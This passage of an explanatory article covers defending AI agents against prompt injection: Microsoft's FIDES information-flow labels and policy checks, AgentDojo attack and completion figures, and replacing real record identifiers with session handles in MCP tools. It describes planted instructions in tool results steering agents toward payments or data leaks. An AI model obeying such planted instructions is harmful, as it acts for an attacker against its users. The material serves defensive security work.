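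*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels like those GitHub's server can attach to its results. One label marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The other lists who may read the data, rather than just marking it public or private. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

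Ordinary code then checks each tool call against a policy, which can include two rules:

- A call with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is on its list of readers.

Under the second rule, an email that draws on Wyke's price sheet could go to Marta but not to Tom.

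Putting every value into variables would leave the planning model little information to plan with, so FIDES hides a value only if reading it would make the context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can also query an isolated model about a hidden value and restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves very little room for a planted instruction. For example, it can check whether an email contains a meeting request and, if so, pass the date and participants to the calendar tool without reading them.

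An outsider who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data that led to those calls, and Costa and colleagues exclude this kind of leak from their guarantee.

FIDES can also guarantee that the planning model writes only variable names that exist, and it can distinguish a variable from a typed value. If `open_document` accepted only variables, those variables would work like session handles. But the policy treats whatever the user types as trusted, which doesn't suit a public chatbot like the one Shah tested.

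### How much work FIDES can still do

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack applications. They compared it with an ordinary agent that reads every tool result, and ran both agents with and without the policy checks. The table shows results with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. Completion rates come from runs without attacks, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four applications.

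| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The attack figures come from the researchers' own recount. The benchmark counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected and rejected all three. The benchmark successes they rejected across the whole test included attacks where the policy had blocked the call, attacks where the policy allowed the action, and attacks that changed only the wording of a reply.

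The policy checks stopped the attacks for both agents. With the checks on, FIDES raised the task completion rate by about eight percentage points on average, and by 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

With GPT-4o, average completion fell from 84.3% for the unprotected agent to 50.0%, which doesn't support Costa and colleagues' description of the loss as modest. Their 6.3-point figure for o1 compares the two agents with the checks off, when neither has the guarantee.

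Some of the loss is unavoidable because many banking tasks ask the agent to carry out instructions it reads in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust level of the context. Without the checks, FIDES's completion rate was 17 points higher with o1 than with GPT-4o, so newer models may lose less.

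The test also favoured FIDES because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker could write to.

The main limitation for hiding identifiers is that the researchers created variables only for untrusted values, not for confidential ones, so the results don't show how well an agent works when it can't read document numbers or customer names.

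### Short handles and accuracy

A handle can make the model's calls more accurate as well as harder to abuse. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) reports that replacing UUIDs with readable names, or even with numbers counted from zero, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations, but it gives no figures.

Bhayani (2026) explains in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* that when a model has to fill in a UUID, it may produce a plausible one that doesn't exist in the system. Bhayani recommends plain integers, which are easier for the model to get right.

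If those integers are the real record numbers, however, the change makes errors more dangerous, because a wrong number may belong to somebody else's record. A handle is as short as a plain integer but leads nowhere outside the conversation:

| Value in the call | Likely result if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| Random UUID | No such record |
| Real record number | Possibly another customer's record |
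| Session handle | No such entry, or another document from the same conversation |

Even with handles, the model may open doc-3 when it should open doc-2. Tom would then get an answer from the wrong parking note, but he is allowed to read both.

Anthropic also suggests letting the model choose between a concise tool result without identifiers and a detailed one that includes them. In its Slack example, the concise result takes 72 tokens and the detailed one takes 206. This saves context space but isn't a security measure, since the model can request the detailed version whenever its own instructions or an attacker's lead it to.

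Another of Anthropic's suggestions is more useful for keeping identifiers secret. A developer can build one tool that finds a free time and books it, instead of separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. The intermediate identifiers can then stay inside the tool.

### What hiding identifiers costs

When the model cites a document by writing "doc-2" beside a sentence, the application can replace that handle with the document's title and a link before Tom reads the reply. The replacement has to match the whole handle, or "doc-12" will become the title of doc-1 followed by a 2. Any handle the application misses will mean nothing to a colleague who receives the reply by email.

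Users also type real identifiers into the chat. If Tom reads "20417" on a printed notice and enters it, `open_document` will reject it. The developer can add a tool that takes a real number and returns a handle, but that tool accepts any number the model sends, so it must run the full check on Tom's rights.

Connecting tools from different vendors is harder. Suppose Wyke's document server issues doc-2 and the model passes it to another company's email server as an attachment. The email server has no table to look it up in. The application that runs the model can keep the table itself and insert the real value just before each call, as FIDES does with its variables. The second vendor then receives the real identifier, so the application has to decide whether to share it.

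MCP doesn't appear to specify how servers should do this. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the authentication changes in each revision of the specification up to the latest, dated 28 July 2026. The listed changes concern OAuth, application registration and token checking. None covers handles for individual records, and Dhamsania writes that the protocol has never standardised what callers may access.

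A developer who builds handles into an MCP server should therefore not rely on a session identifier to protect them, because it shows which conversation a request belongs to but not who sent it. If the server uses only the session identifier to find doc-2, anyone who obtains that identifier can open the document. The shared server made a similar mistake when it used Marta's stored token for Tom's request. The MCP server can prevent this by storing the user's ID with each table and checking it against the caller's token on every call.

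Handles also complicate investigations. If Tom's assistant discloses something it shouldn't, a record of the conversation shows only that the model opened doc-2. To identify the document, an investigator needs the table from that session, which the server may have deleted when the session ended. The server should therefore log the real number with each handle it issues, in a place the model can't read. That log links users to the documents they looked up, so it needs its own access rules.

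Unknown handles are worth logging too, but they are weaker evidence of an attack when they come from a language model. ESAPI's documentation treats an unknown reference as a likely attack, since a browser normally sends back only what the page gave it, but a language model may request doc-4 only because it has miscounted.
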